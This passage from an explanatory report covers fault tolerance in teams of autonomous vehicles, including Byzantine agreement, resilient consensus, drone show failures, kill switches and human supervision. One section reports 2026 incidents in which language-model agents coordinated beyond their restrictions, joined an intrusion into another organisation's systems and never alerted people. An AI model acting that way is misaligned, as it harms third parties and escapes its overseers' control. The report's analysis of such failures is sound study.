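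The test adds little work if the team already rotates strips among its members, as the fishers of Alanya rotated their fishing spots. It works only for stationary obstacles. If aircraft 4 turned to avoid a bird, the bird will be gone before aircraft 3 arrives, and the only evidence for it will be aircraft 4's own report.

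## What if a member lies, or most of the team is wrong?

Most of the checks described so far rely on what members tell one another. Observers share what they can see, robots vote on their neighbours, and aircraft 4 reports the bird it turned to avoid. These methods can usually tolerate one mistaken report. They do much worse against a Byzantine member, which may send false or contradictory messages to different teammates. It may be a captured aircraft, or just one with a faulty radio that garbles the same number differently on each link. Engineers call both kinds liars or traitors, without implying intent.

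### Three generals and a traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all the loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

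Suppose aircraft 1 tells aircraft 2 and 3 whether to search east or west, and the two then compare what they heard. Aircraft 2 received "east", but aircraft 3 reports receiving "west". Either aircraft 3 is lying about its order, or aircraft 1 sent two different orders. Aircraft 2 gets the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which aircraft is lying. It has to go east, because aircraft 1 may be honest. But if aircraft 3 is honest, it has to go west for the same reason. When aircraft 1 is the liar, the two honest aircraft therefore fly in opposite directions, and no procedure for three members can prevent this.

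In general, a team needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* liars. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger teams to the case of three. If six members could cope with two liars, three generals could each simulate two of the six. A single traitor would then control only two simulated members, so the three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same limit applies even if the generals only need to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of one another.

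With a fourth member, a team can cope with one liar. Aircraft 1 sends its order to aircraft 2, 3 and 4. Each of them tells the other two what it heard, then follows the majority of its three reports. If aircraft 4 lies about an order to go east, aircraft 2 still has two reports of "east" against one of "west". If aircraft 1 is the liar and sends "east", "east" and "west", the three honest aircraft all have the same three reports, so they all go east.

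Each extra liar requires another round of relaying, so the number of messages grows quickly. Four members need nine messages to agree on one order despite one liar. Seven need 156 messages with two liars, and ten need 3,609 with three. The underwater team that Bolster and Marshall simulated could send about ten messages a minute. At that rate, seven vehicles would take more than a quarter of an hour to agree on a single order.

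So the five aircraft on the moor can cope with one liar but not two. Coping with even one depends on three assumptions about their radios: every message arrives correctly, the receiver knows who sent it, and a member can detect that a message is missing. An enemy can break the first assumption by jamming the link and the second by faking the sender's name.

Digital signatures remove much of the difficulty. A signature lets any recipient check who wrote a message and whether anybody has altered it. Aircraft 3 can no longer invent an order from aircraft 1, and if aircraft 1 signs both "east" and "west", its teammates can show each other the two orders. Lamport and colleagues found that with unforgeable messages the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. In the procedure described in University of Wisconsin lecture notes, also called *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, each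 lieutenant adds its signature to every order it receives, forwards it, and keeps a list of the orders. If the list contains two different orders, the commander is a traitor.

But an attacker who captures aircraft 4 probably captures its signing key as well, and can sign false reports that pass every check. The team can also agree on a wrong order. If aircraft 1 is honest but misidentifies a boulder in its camera image as the missing vehicle, the procedure will reliably send the whole team to the boulder.

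Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable for generals who differ in judgement, but less convincing for machines with sensors. If two aircraft see the vehicle clearly and two are looking at the same spot through cloud, the honest members are evenly divided, and a liar can tip the vote towards an answer that is plainly wrong.

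### Dropping the extremes

Members often need to agree on a number, such as a heading or a target's position. The simplest way is for each to keep averaging its own value with its neighbours' until all the values match. This fails badly if even one member doesn't follow the rule. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) notes that one member can bring the whole group to any value just by holding its own constant.

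LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, set out a remedy that uses only what each member hears from its neighbours. Its name is the weighted-mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The designer first chooses *F*, the number of liars the team should tolerate. At each step, a member does the following:

- It takes the neighbours' values that are higher than its own and drops the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
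- It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
- It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose aircraft 3 has a heading of 90 degrees, and its neighbours report 88, 91, 92 and a false 180. The average of all five headings is 108.2, so the false report would turn aircraft 3 by about 18 degrees. With *F* set to 1, aircraft 3 drops 180 from the values above its own and 88 from those below. It then averages 90, 91 and 92 to get 91.

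The rule works because it removes any extreme value a liar reports. If there is only one liar, at most one reported value can be higher than every honest one, and the rule drops the highest. Any false value that remains must therefore lie between two honest values. Aircraft 3 never has to work out who is lying, but as a result it discards an honest report of 88.

The liar keeps some influence. If it reports 80 instead of 180, aircraft 3 drops 80 and 92 and arrives at 89.7 instead of 91. A liar can push the team around between 88 and 92 in this way but can't push it outside that range. This is a strong guarantee when the honest aircraft start close together. If their headings range from 60 to 120, the liar can still do a lot of damage within the permitted range. (Headings near north also need special treatment, since 359 and 1 are two degrees apart but have an average of 180.)

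### What the rule demands of the radio network

A member that discards values needs enough neighbours that some values remain. Suppose each aircraft on the moor can hear only the aircraft in the next strip, so aircraft 1 hears only aircraft 2. If *F* is 1, aircraft 1 discards that value every time and never changes its heading, even if no member is lying.

More links don't always solve the problem. Suppose six aircraft are split into two groups of three, and each aircraft receives the headings of the other two in its group and one from the other group. The first group has a heading of 90 and the second has a heading of 120. Every aircraft in the first group receives 90, 90 and 120, drops the 120 and stays at 90. Those in the second group drop the 90 and stay at 120. The groups will never agree, even though each aircraft has three links. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for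 Consensus and Contagion* (2012) makes the general point that even networks with many links per member can fail in this way.

The key property of the network is robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. This stops the team from splitting into groups that each discard everything they hear from outside. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks*, W-MSR is certain to work if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than *F* liars among its neighbours.

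If the whole team has at most *F* liars, the requirement is instead (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robustness, according to *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022). A network is (*r*, *s*)-robust if, for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least *r* neighbours outside that group, or at least *s* members across the two groups have at least *r* neighbours outside their own group.

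If each aircraft on the moor can hear those up to two strips away, the team has seven of its ten possible links. This network is (2, 2)-robust, so the team can tolerate one liar. But if a hill blocks the link between aircraft 1 and aircraft 3, aircraft 1 has only one neighbour and the team is no longer guaranteed to tolerate a liar. *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) gives an example of a (3, 3)-robust network that loses this property if any one of its links fails.

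The guarantee for the whole team also assumes that the liar tells all its neighbours the same thing, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) states. A radio broadcast that everyone can hear comes close to ensuring this, but separate links to each neighbour do not.

Checking a network for robustness means comparing every pair of separate groups. Five aircraft have 90 such pairs, but 20 have about 1.7 billion, and the check is out of date as soon as the aircraft move. Researchers have looked for ways around this. The Voronoi work shows that a common arrangement, in which robots are linked if the areas of ground nearest to them touch, is automatically robust enough for one liar. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* describes how robots can choose positions that make resilient communication most likely when links are uncertain. *Minimal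 Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) studies how to reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links, which would save radio capacity but leave few links to spare.

The mathematics seems sound. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) reworked the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step, and found imprecise and missing steps in the original, but the result held. However, a real team may not be able to know *F* in advance, since an attacker who has captured one aircraft may well have captured three.

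### Flocks and ledgers

Members of a flock need to agree on a heading while they move, and their movement changes which of them can communicate. Kelsey Saulnier and colleagues (2017) combined W-MSR with a controller that keeps the robots close enough to keep their network above the required level of robustness. In simulations, the cooperative robots agreed on a direction within the range of their own starting values, despite uncooperative members. The simulated robots could move freely in any direction, which fixed-wing aircraft can't do, and staying close together doesn't suit a team that has to spread out over a moor.

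Later work dealt with an attacker who invents members. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) simulated a team that had to agree on the position of a stationary target and then arrange itself around it. The network appeared to be (2, 2)-robust, so W-MSR could tolerate one liar. W-MSR alone failed when the attacker added two false robots. The paper's method has the robots pool their evidence about which members are fake before they average anything. This order makes sense because a limit on the number of liars is useless if one attacker can pose as any number of members.

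The team can also keep a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, with a copy on every member. This counters a traitor that tells different members different things, because they can all compare its reports with the same record. The ledger can also limit how much influence is available, so that an attacker gains little by creating fake identities.

Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo (2023) tested this with up to 24 physical robots and more than 100 simulated ones. The robots had to work together to estimate a property of their surroundings. They needed digital tokens to take part, and a program on the ledger distributed the tokens according to how useful each robot's contributions appeared. Byzantine robots soon ran out of tokens and lost their influence on the result. A 2023 framework by Hanqing Zhao and colleagues extended the idea from one specially designed task to a wider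 range of measurements.

These are some of the best results in this field, because real robots maintained the ledger themselves. But they were small, slow ground robots in a laboratory. A team in the air would have to keep its ledger up to date over a jammed radio link. If the team splits in two, each half may build its own version of the ledger, and they have to decide which version to keep when they meet again.

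The token system can also penalize the wrong robot. Robots can usually check a reading only by comparing it with other robots' readings, so a robot that is right when the rest are wrong will lose tokens just as a lying one would.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting works well when members don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five aircraft each misjudge an object 10% of the time, independently of one another. A majority is wrong only if at least three misjudge it at once. This happens about 0.9% of the time, less than a tenth as often as a single aircraft is wrong.

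Now suppose the aircraft also share a flaw, such as a recognition system that mistakes a certain kind of shadow for a vehicle, and that this flaw misleads all five in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, the majority is still wrong 0.9% of the time. The total chance of a wrong majority is then about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high as without the flaw.

Adding members barely helps if they share a flaw. With nine aircraft, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.09% without a shared flaw, but only to about 5.1% with one, and no number of extra aircraft can bring it below 5%. The vote also looks most convincing when the flaw takes effect, because all the members agree.

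Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several members fail at once for the same reason. It defeats the filtering rule too. Suppose aircraft 3 has the correct heading of 90 and receives a correct 88 from aircraft 2, while a bad software update has led the other three to report 120, 121 and 122. With *F* at 1, aircraft 3 drops 122 and also 88, the only correct heading it received, then averages the rest to get 110.3.

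W-MSR isn't designed to handle this, since three members are faulty and it allows for only one. Designers often choose *F* by estimating how many members might fail in a mission from how often single vehicles fail. That estimate can be too low when members share a flaw, because the right value of *F* may then be the size of the whole team.

### Mixing designs

The obvious remedy is to give the five aircraft different cameras and recognition software from different companies, so that one flaw is less likely to mislead all of them. How much this helps depends on how many designs the team uses and how flawed each one is.

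Suppose that each design has its own flaw, which in 5% of cases misleads every aircraft with that design, and that the flaws are independent. Each aircraft still makes its own mistakes 10% of the time.

| Equipment on the five aircraft | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| One design, with no shared flaw | 0.9% |
| One design for all five | 5.8% |
| Three designs, on two, two and one aircraft | 4.1% |
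| Five different designs | 2.4% |

Using three designs helps less than one might expect, because there are more possible flaws, and if a design used by two aircraft is flawed, only one more mistake is needed for a wrong majority. Five designs do better, but they take five times the development work and reduce the chance of a wrong majority by only a little more than half.

Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because different designs don't fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran a million tests on them. Most versions were very reliable, but different versions failed on the same tests more often than they would have by chance, since programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Recognition systems that different companies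 train on similar pictures may well fail on the same cases too.

Diversity has other drawbacks. A force has to test and repair several designs, and crews have to learn them. The designs also need a common message format, and a mistake in that format would affect all of them. A mixed team is also harder to monitor, since learned models such as ALADDIN's don't transfer well between types of vehicle.

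A cheaper option is to vary only the part most likely to mislead the whole team. For example, all five aircraft could use satellite navigation, while two also estimate their position by matching the ground below to a map. If an enemy faked the satellite signal, the two kinds of position estimate would disagree. The team would have to treat that conflict as a warning rather than settle it by majority vote, which the three aircraft without maps would win.

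### Two drone shows

On 25 May 2026, a show with about 1,000 illuminated drones went wrong over Sydney Harbour during the Vivid Sydney festival. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, recorded that 89 of them were lost when they hit the water or the ground. Six came down on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*). Nobody was hurt. The organisers first cancelled the next two evenings' shows (Nelson, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*) and later replaced all the remaining ones with fireworks.

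The operator, Skymagic, told LBC that some drones had made failsafe landings "in response to compromised positional accuracy". In the company's longer account, reported in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off triggered the landings, and the pilots ordered the fleet to stop in the air, then brought the unaffected drones home. Skymagic thought foul play unlikely but had not ruled anything out.

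Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, also report that radio interference was blamed. The ATSB has not confirmed this. Its notice lists a data-link problem among the accident's categories, but at the end of May the investigators were still collecting evidence and expected to publish their report in the last quarter of 2026.

The number of losses alone makes a shared cause very likely. If each drone had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing during a show, about ten losses would be normal, 20 would be rare and 89 practically impossible. According to Skymagic, the fallen drones responded as designed when they could no longer determine their position reliably. Landing is a sensible response for one drone in trouble, but it becomes a hazard when dozens land at once over a crowded harbour.

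The 89 were still fewer than one in ten of the fleet, so comparison with the majority could have picked them out. But an earlier accident in Melbourne involved most of the fleet. In July 2023 an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour and lost 427 of them in the water. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* attributes the losses to wind above the drones' shared limit of 8 metres a second. In the show area, the wind was more than twice that limit.

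The failure spread within two minutes. Fifteen seconds after the first launch, 45 drones reported errors, mostly because they were out of position. Another 78 did so in the next half-minute. The swarm then moved out over the water as programmed, and soon more than half of its drones were reporting errors. The pilot ordered the drones to hold their positions, but the control station lost contact with almost 400 of them in about 20 seconds. Most of those came down in the harbour, while seven drones were still following the show program.

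A monitor that compared each drone with its neighbours would have done badly here, because once most of the swarm was out of position, the seven drones that still followed the plan were the outliers. Comparing each drone with the plan worked, and the control station raised errors almost at once. But a list of errors for each drone doesn't show that the errors share a cause, and the pilot had never before seen more than one drone report an autopilot failure at a time.

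Different software wouldn't have helped much either if every drone had the same small motors. The team needed a measurement from outside the group. The control station was displaying the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know about this function and the software gave no alert. The crew had relied on a handheld meter at ground level, which showed 12 to 14 knots, below the limit of 15.6. The operator now sends up a single drone to test the wind in the show area before each launch.

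Neither show involved a team in the full sense. The Melbourne drones flew through a list of timed points and had no sensors to avoid one another, so the accidents can't show how well teammates could have judged each other. They do show that identical machines can quickly fail in numbers that would seem absurd if the machines failed independently. A designer who assumes only one or two members will be faulty should have a reason to think the same gust or radio fault won't reach all the others.

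### Groups that make their own rules

A team can also go wrong together when its members settle on a rule that nobody gave them. In 2026, this happened on a large scale in populations of software agents, which are language-model programs that carry out tasks on computers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents in which agents that OpenAI had deployed for other purposes began to coordinate, although their restrictions gave them no approved way to do so.

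In the first, which began in May, agents made about 17,000 edits to a disused website under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. In the second, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in a several-day intrusion into another organisation's systems.

Both groups developed norms. In the second incident, the agents adopted conventions for identifying themselves, replying, and claiming or stopping work on something they shared. Some agents came to direct hundreds of others, though nobody had put them in charge, but this arrangement sometimes broke down. Simon says these conventions spread by imitation and that several agents came up with the same ones independently. The record doesn't show how consistently the agents followed the norms or what happened to agents that broke them.

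What peer monitoring there was did little good. Some agents refused to join in or challenged the others, and at least one used the group's veto convention to stop an action. But the investigators found that such hesitation very rarely changed what an agent did. A few agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

Many of the agents also acted on the false assumption that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to see whether they had completed it legitimately. A scorer existed but made no such check. The assumption came from a document, and the agents confirmed it to one another though none of them had observed such a check. Their confirmations added no evidence because they all went back to that document. By Simon's account, some agents had begun to sign their messages, which made it possible to check who had written a message but not whether it was true.

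Simon concludes that a group's success at coordinating, holding accurate beliefs or staying within its authority is not evidence of success at the other two. This matters for vehicles because a majority vote mainly measures agreement. If four aircraft on the moor had gradually learned to skip the steep ground at the edge of their strips, while the fifth still searched its whole strip, a monitor that learned what was normal from the group would flag the fifth. A written rule about coverage would flag the other four instead, as long as the team could not change the rule.

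The incidents are only partial evidence of how vehicles would behave. The agents wrote in ordinary language and could create new ways of exchanging information. Most vehicles being tested have fixed message formats and narrow controllers, which leave less room to invent conventions. The agents could also exchange tens of thousands of messages without using fuel or revealing their position. Aircraft that use language models to plan their tasks would be more like these agents, but weather, distance and poor radio links would still limit what a group of them could organise.

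Simon worked from published investigations and press reports and did not have access to the agents' full transcripts. The investigators warned that their automated analysis might overstate how much the agents coordinated. Both groups of agents came from the same developer, so the second incident does not independently confirm the first.

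## What should a team do with a member it suspects?

Challenges alone achieved little among the software agents in the 2026 incidents, so a team of vehicles needs more effective responses. These range from inspecting the suspect more closely to destroying it, and radio jamming interferes with nearly all of them.

### From a closer look to a crash

Suppose aircraft 4 has left its strip again and its teammates suspect it. The mildest response is to watch it more closely, which needs a teammate with a working sensor and time to spare. Aircraft 5 can point its camera at aircraft 4 even if the radio is jammed, but it may not be able to send its findings to the others.

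A query needs a two-way link and an answer that somebody can check, such as the position of the tyre tracks that aircraft 4 is following. Under jamming, a healthy aircraft may fail to reply because it never received the query, so the team should treat silence as only weak evidence of capture.

The team can also ignore aircraft 4's data. It should also remove what aircraft 4 reported before anyone suspected it, which it can do only if it has labelled every entry in its shared map with the source. Each aircraft can make the change on its own, but if jamming stops the decision from reaching aircraft 1, that aircraft's map will still show strip 4 as searched while the others' maps do not.

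Aircraft 4 loses its role when a teammate takes over its strip. The team needs spare capacity and agreement on who steps in. If the radio is jammed, two aircraft may take the same strip, or none may take it. Automatic handovers may also fail to start. In MEXC's *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, a repost of a January 2026 Forbes article, Auterion's chief executive Lorenz Meier describes how drones running its Nemyx software exchange their locations, targets and a "heartbeat" signal. A captured drone that kept sending its heartbeat would presumably not count as lost, so no teammate would take over its target.

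Replacing a leader is harder because the followers need a successor before they stop taking orders from the old one. DefenseScoop reported that in the January demonstration at Camp Blanding, one drone acted as leader and guided three others to their targets.

To take away a member's ability to release weapons, a team needs a lock that the member's own software can't open. The team could send an order to disarm, or the weapon could require a permission that expires every few minutes unless someone renews it. Jamming that blocks the order leaves the weapon live, while jamming that blocks renewals makes the weapons safe once their permissions expire, on healthy members as well as aberrant ones.

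A forced return or landing needs a reliable position estimate, somewhere safe to come down and an autopilot that accepts commands from outside the suspect's main computer. If jamming blocks the command, the result depends on how the designers programmed the aircraft to respond to a lost link. An automatic landing can be dangerous in the wrong place, as the Sydney drone show illustrates.

Expulsion cuts a member off from the network. If the team encrypts its messages with a shared key, it has to send a new key to everyone except aircraft 4. If jamming keeps the new key from reaching aircraft 1, the team has expelled that aircraft too. Aircraft 4 is also still in the air, and its former teammates can no longer send it a correction.

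To destroy a suspect, a team needs either a weapon on another vehicle or a device on the suspect that ends its flight. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a device of the second kind, which the US Army Research Laboratory built for test flights. The laboratory's procedures gave every aircraft its own operator and safety observer, which was impractical for large groups. With the new system, one person at a ground station has a numbered switch for each of up to eight aircraft. Each aircraft carries a separate radio, battery and small computer that can cut the power to its flight controller, so the switch works even if the flight controller has failed. A "kill-all" switch is for cases where several aircraft fail at once or nobody can tell which one is at fault.

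On the bench, all eight units responded within a fraction of a second. In a field test with an aircraft on the ground, the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds after the cut because the motor controllers had their own power. Marshall and Everson had not yet tested the system in flight. A kill command makes the aircraft crash. They left a version with a controlled landing to future work. If the radio link fails, the device does nothing and the aircraft keeps flying.

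Jamming interferes least with responses that teammates carry out themselves, such as watching aircraft 4, ignoring its data and taking over its work. To change what aircraft 4 itself does, either a command has to reach it or the right default behavior has to be already programmed into it.

### How much one alarm is worth

Which response is justified depends on how likely the suspect is to be aberrant, and a single alarm is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one vehicle in a team of 100 is aberrant. The monitor detects 95% of aberrant vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy ones. On average, it flags 0.95 aberrant vehicles and 1.98 healthy ones (2% of 99). The chance that a flagged vehicle is aberrant is therefore:

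0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1.98) = 32%

A second, independent check with the same error rates helps a great deal. Both checks flag the aberrant vehicle about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), but they both flag a given healthy vehicle only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). The chance that a vehicle flagged by both is aberrant rises to:

0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 99 × 0.0004) = 96%

The price is that the team now misses about 10% of aberrant vehicles instead of 5%.

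The 96% figure holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that a healthy vehicle that fails the first check is no more likely than other healthy vehicles to fail the second. This is rarely true on the moor. If aircraft 4 is following tyre tracks, it will fail a check on its strip, a comparison with its neighbours and a prediction of its path, all for the same good reason. Two teammates that rely on the position aircraft 4 broadcasts will both make a mistake if that position is wrong. Repeating a check ten seconds later adds little, because the wind or the tracks will still be there.

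If one in ten of the first check's false alarms has a cause that always sets off the second check too, the 96% falls to 79%. If half of them do, it falls to 47%.

Drones from different makers may not be independent either, because they can run the same software. Auterion (2025) announced that Nemyx could coordinate drones from different manufacturers through the company's operating system. A bug in the shared software could affect all of them, even if their motors and cameras differ. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as a radar measurement of aircraft 4's position or a photograph of the tracks it reports following.

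### When to act

If *p* is the chance that the suspect is aberrant, the team should act when:

*p* × cost of leaving a rogue member in place > (1 − *p*) × cost of removing a healthy one

The team can measure losses in money, search time or expected injuries, as long as it uses the same unit for both sides. Suppose leaving a rogue aircraft in place causes a loss of 100 units. The table uses invented losses to show how sure the team should be before choosing each of four responses.

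| Response | Cost if the member is healthy | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1% |
| Ignoring its data | 10 | 9% |
| Forced return | 50 | 33% |
| Destruction | 400 | 80% |

One alarm puts the probability that a member is aberrant at 32%. That is enough to justify querying the member and ignoring its data, but not quite enough to justify forcing it to return. Two independent alarms would justify even destroying it. If half the false alarms overlap, two alarms justify forcing it to return but not destroying it.

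The table's figures apply only when a response prevents all the harm, and often it doesn't. Ignoring aircraft 4's data protects the map but won't stop aircraft 4 from flying into aircraft 5. Designers should count only the harm each response would prevent, and compare the responses with one another. At 96%, destruction passes the test, but so does a forced return, which would lose an eighth as much if the team is wrong. The team should destroy the aircraft only if it has reason to think that a return order won't work.

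A team should try reversible steps first, as Ostrom's communities do, and the decision rule shows how much they can help. Suppose a healthy aircraft's answer to a query passes a check 90% of the time, and an aberrant one's passes 20% of the time. After one alarm, the probability *p* that the aircraft is aberrant is 32%. An answer that fails the check raises *p* to 79%, and one that passes lowers it to about 10%. The team loses 1 unit by making the query, and either result leaves it fairly sure about the aircraft.

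When a suspected member could do harm quickly, the team may have to skip the early steps. An aircraft flying at 20 metres a second covers 600 metres while its teammates wait 30 seconds for an answer, so in deciding whether to leave it in place, the team has to consider the harm it could do in that time.

### Turning the team against itself

A team that expels members too readily will shrink even without an enemy. If the 100 vehicles run a check every ten minutes and expel every vehicle it flags, they will lose about 11 of their 99 healthy members in the first hour.

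An enemy can speed this up by tricking the team into expelling healthy members. A fake satellite signal near one aircraft may push it far enough off course for its teammates to expel it, and a jammer aimed at one aircraft can make it look unresponsive. A captured member can file false complaints about the others. Each of these methods takes less effort than shooting the aircraft down, because the team itself removes the aircraft.

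Expulsions also weaken the team's defence against liars. A team needs at least four aircraft to cope with one liar. The team on the moor has five, so it can no longer cope if the liar gets two healthy aircraft expelled.

The decision rule doesn't protect against this, because its value for *p* comes from the error rates of ordinary checks, which don't apply when an attacker can choose when and where to cause false alarms. Designers could limit the team to, for example, one expulsion an hour without a person's approval, though this would help an attacker who has actually captured three members. They could also have the team suspend members instead of expelling them, and readmit a suspended member after it has correctly reported several landmarks that its teammates already know. A faulty aircraft would probably fail this test, though a captured one might pass by reporting accurately until it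 was readmitted.

The number of members flagged at once is also useful evidence. In a team of 100, two or three is normal at these error rates. Twenty suggests a gust of wind, a bad update or an attack on the monitor, and expelling all 20 would be the wrong response to any of these.

### A watchdog on board

Peers are one possible judge. Another is a watchdog, a separate device on each vehicle that checks it against fixed limits and can take control. Lutz, D’Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe one called TACE, which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and its military partners developed for test ranges. (The name stands for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments.)

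In normal flight, the software under test sends waypoints to the autopilot. The watchdog monitors the aircraft's telemetry, such as its position and bank angle. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog takes control from the software and sends its own commands to the autopilot. The test director sets the limits and the remedies before the flight, so the watchdog doesn't have to diagnose the cause. The watchdog runs on its own processor so that a fault in the software can't disable it.

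At Edwards Air Force Base in California, Lutz and colleagues flew two small, hand-launched aircraft that searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came closer to the first than a fixed separation limit allowed. Without diagnosing the cause, the watchdogs stopped both aircraft from tracking the vehicle and sent them to separate holding points. Neither aircraft was faulty, and each was doing its task sensibly, but their combined behavior was dangerous.

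The ten test scenarios also covered lost radio links, boundary violations and limits on the aircraft itself. They are good evidence that a watchdog can take over a real aircraft in flight, but the tests took place on a range, with limits chosen for the test. It is much less clear that those limits would suit a battle.

The watchdog has a separate processor, but it relies on telemetry from the aircraft it checks, so a faked satellite signal may mislead both. The watchdog also gets information about its surroundings from the ground by radio.

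TACE treats a lost link as a violation and starts the remedy, whereas the Army's kill switch does nothing when its link fails. On a test range, stopping is usually safer. In battle, an enemy with a jammer could end the mission under TACE's rule, or remove the only means of stopping a rogue aircraft under the Army's. A compromise would be to let an aircraft that loses contact finish harmless work, such as photographing its strip, but make it stop before doing anything that could injure someone.

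A watchdog could also give teammates some power over a suspect. Aircraft 5 can't fly aircraft 4, but it could send a signed complaint to aircraft 4's watchdog. After receiving complaints from, say, three members, the watchdog would order a return without involving the suspect's main software. Attackers would then have a reason to target the watchdog's radio, since anyone who could forge three complaints could send the whole team home one by one.

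### A person in charge

A human operator can weigh things that no fixed limit covers, but only if they notice the problem. In his US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Design and Test of an Autonomy Monitoring Service to Detect Divergent Behaviors*, Almannaei (2020) points out that operators lose vigilance because abnormal behaviour is rare, and that small deviations are hard to spot among the many figures on a control screen. He describes a ground-station monitor that simulates the aircraft flying the same plan, taking account of the wind. If the real and simulated aircraft differ too much in position, height, speed, flight mode or waypoints, the monitor alerts the operator, who can send the aircraft home, reload the original plan or keep watching.

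The monitor detected every deviation in tests that included wind and simulated attacks. But the "real" aircraft was also simulated, and perfect detection is less impressive if a monitor also raises many false alarms. The upper limit for normal variation in position averaged about 45 metres, which is small compared with the two-kilometre strips on the moor but too large for aircraft in close formation. The monitor also needs the aircraft's telemetry, and Almannaei left the handling of lost communications to future work.

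The evidence on how many vehicles one person can supervise is thin. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a university study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed about 100 earlier papers. These papers covered groups of two to 20 vehicles, and none was a field study of realistic missions. ASSURE also estimated the workload of supervising up to 100 delivery drones, but it used a computer model rather than tests with people. US civil rules still require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026).

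The best field evidence on whether one person can supervise a large swarm comes from a military trial at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Commanders wearing virtual-reality headsets directed a mix of real and simulated aircraft and ground robots. They chose a task, such as surveying a building, and the software usually picked the vehicles. A model using data from sensors on the commanders' bodies produced 12,181 usable estimates of workload, of which 3.2% counted as overload. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* adds that these episodes were frequent but lasted only a few minutes each.

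That positive answer needs some qualification, because only two people served as commanders. Both were trained members of the team that developed the system, and others from that team helped them. The trial also didn't test whether the commanders could spot a rogue member. What happened when vehicles misbehaved is more relevant here.

On 17 November, a commander launched a mission with 81 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, but the display stopped receiving position data. Almost immediately, older aircraft began to fall, probably because of the wind. People nearby asked for a recall, but the commander couldn't issue one until the data returned. The recall attempts began about six minutes after the launch. Later in the shift, several ground robots didn't respond as expected, and sorting them out overloaded the commander.

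The other commander felt "red lined" when the software chose vehicles unreliably, which meant picking each one by hand. Dealing with a suspect vehicle requires the same manual selection. This commander also said "We were flying blind" about a period when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. A person in that situation can't tell whether a vehicle has left its sector or the display is out of date.

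Researchers often estimate the number of drones one person can control with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes. In its simplest form:

fan-out = time a drone can work after each instruction ÷ time the operator spends on it

If each drone can work for ten minutes after 30 seconds of an operator's attention, one operator can handle 20 drones. If the operator spends five minutes investigating a suspect, ten other drones don't get their 30 seconds. With the error rates used earlier, a team of 100 would produce about three flags at its first check. Investigating each for two minutes would take six of the operator's next ten minutes, and two of the three would usually be false alarms.

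An operator can't review every response, but can reasonably review the few that are irreversible. Peers could watch a member, ignore its data or take over its work without human approval, since mistakes in these steps do little damage. The watchdog could enforce physical limits that people set before the mission. Expulsion and destruction would wait for the operator's decision, which also carries legal duties.

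Jamming stops this arrangement from working when it matters most. *GURU* notes that in DARPA's CODE programme, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and no satellite navigation. Such trials can show that aircraft keep working together without contact, but a commander who is out of contact can't approve an expulsion. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand how severe a response the team may make by itself. That limit should probably depend on how much harm waiting would do, which is little for five unarmed aircraft searching a moor.

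### Limiting a fault that nobody has traced

All these responses assume that the team knows which members to suspect. Malware that spreads between members may infect most of the team before anyone is sure where it started. Hand and Watson (2025), in *Faulted Agent Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for ways to slow the spread without identifying the infected members. They had collected 148 ways social insects resist epidemics and invasions, and tested two based on ant nests.

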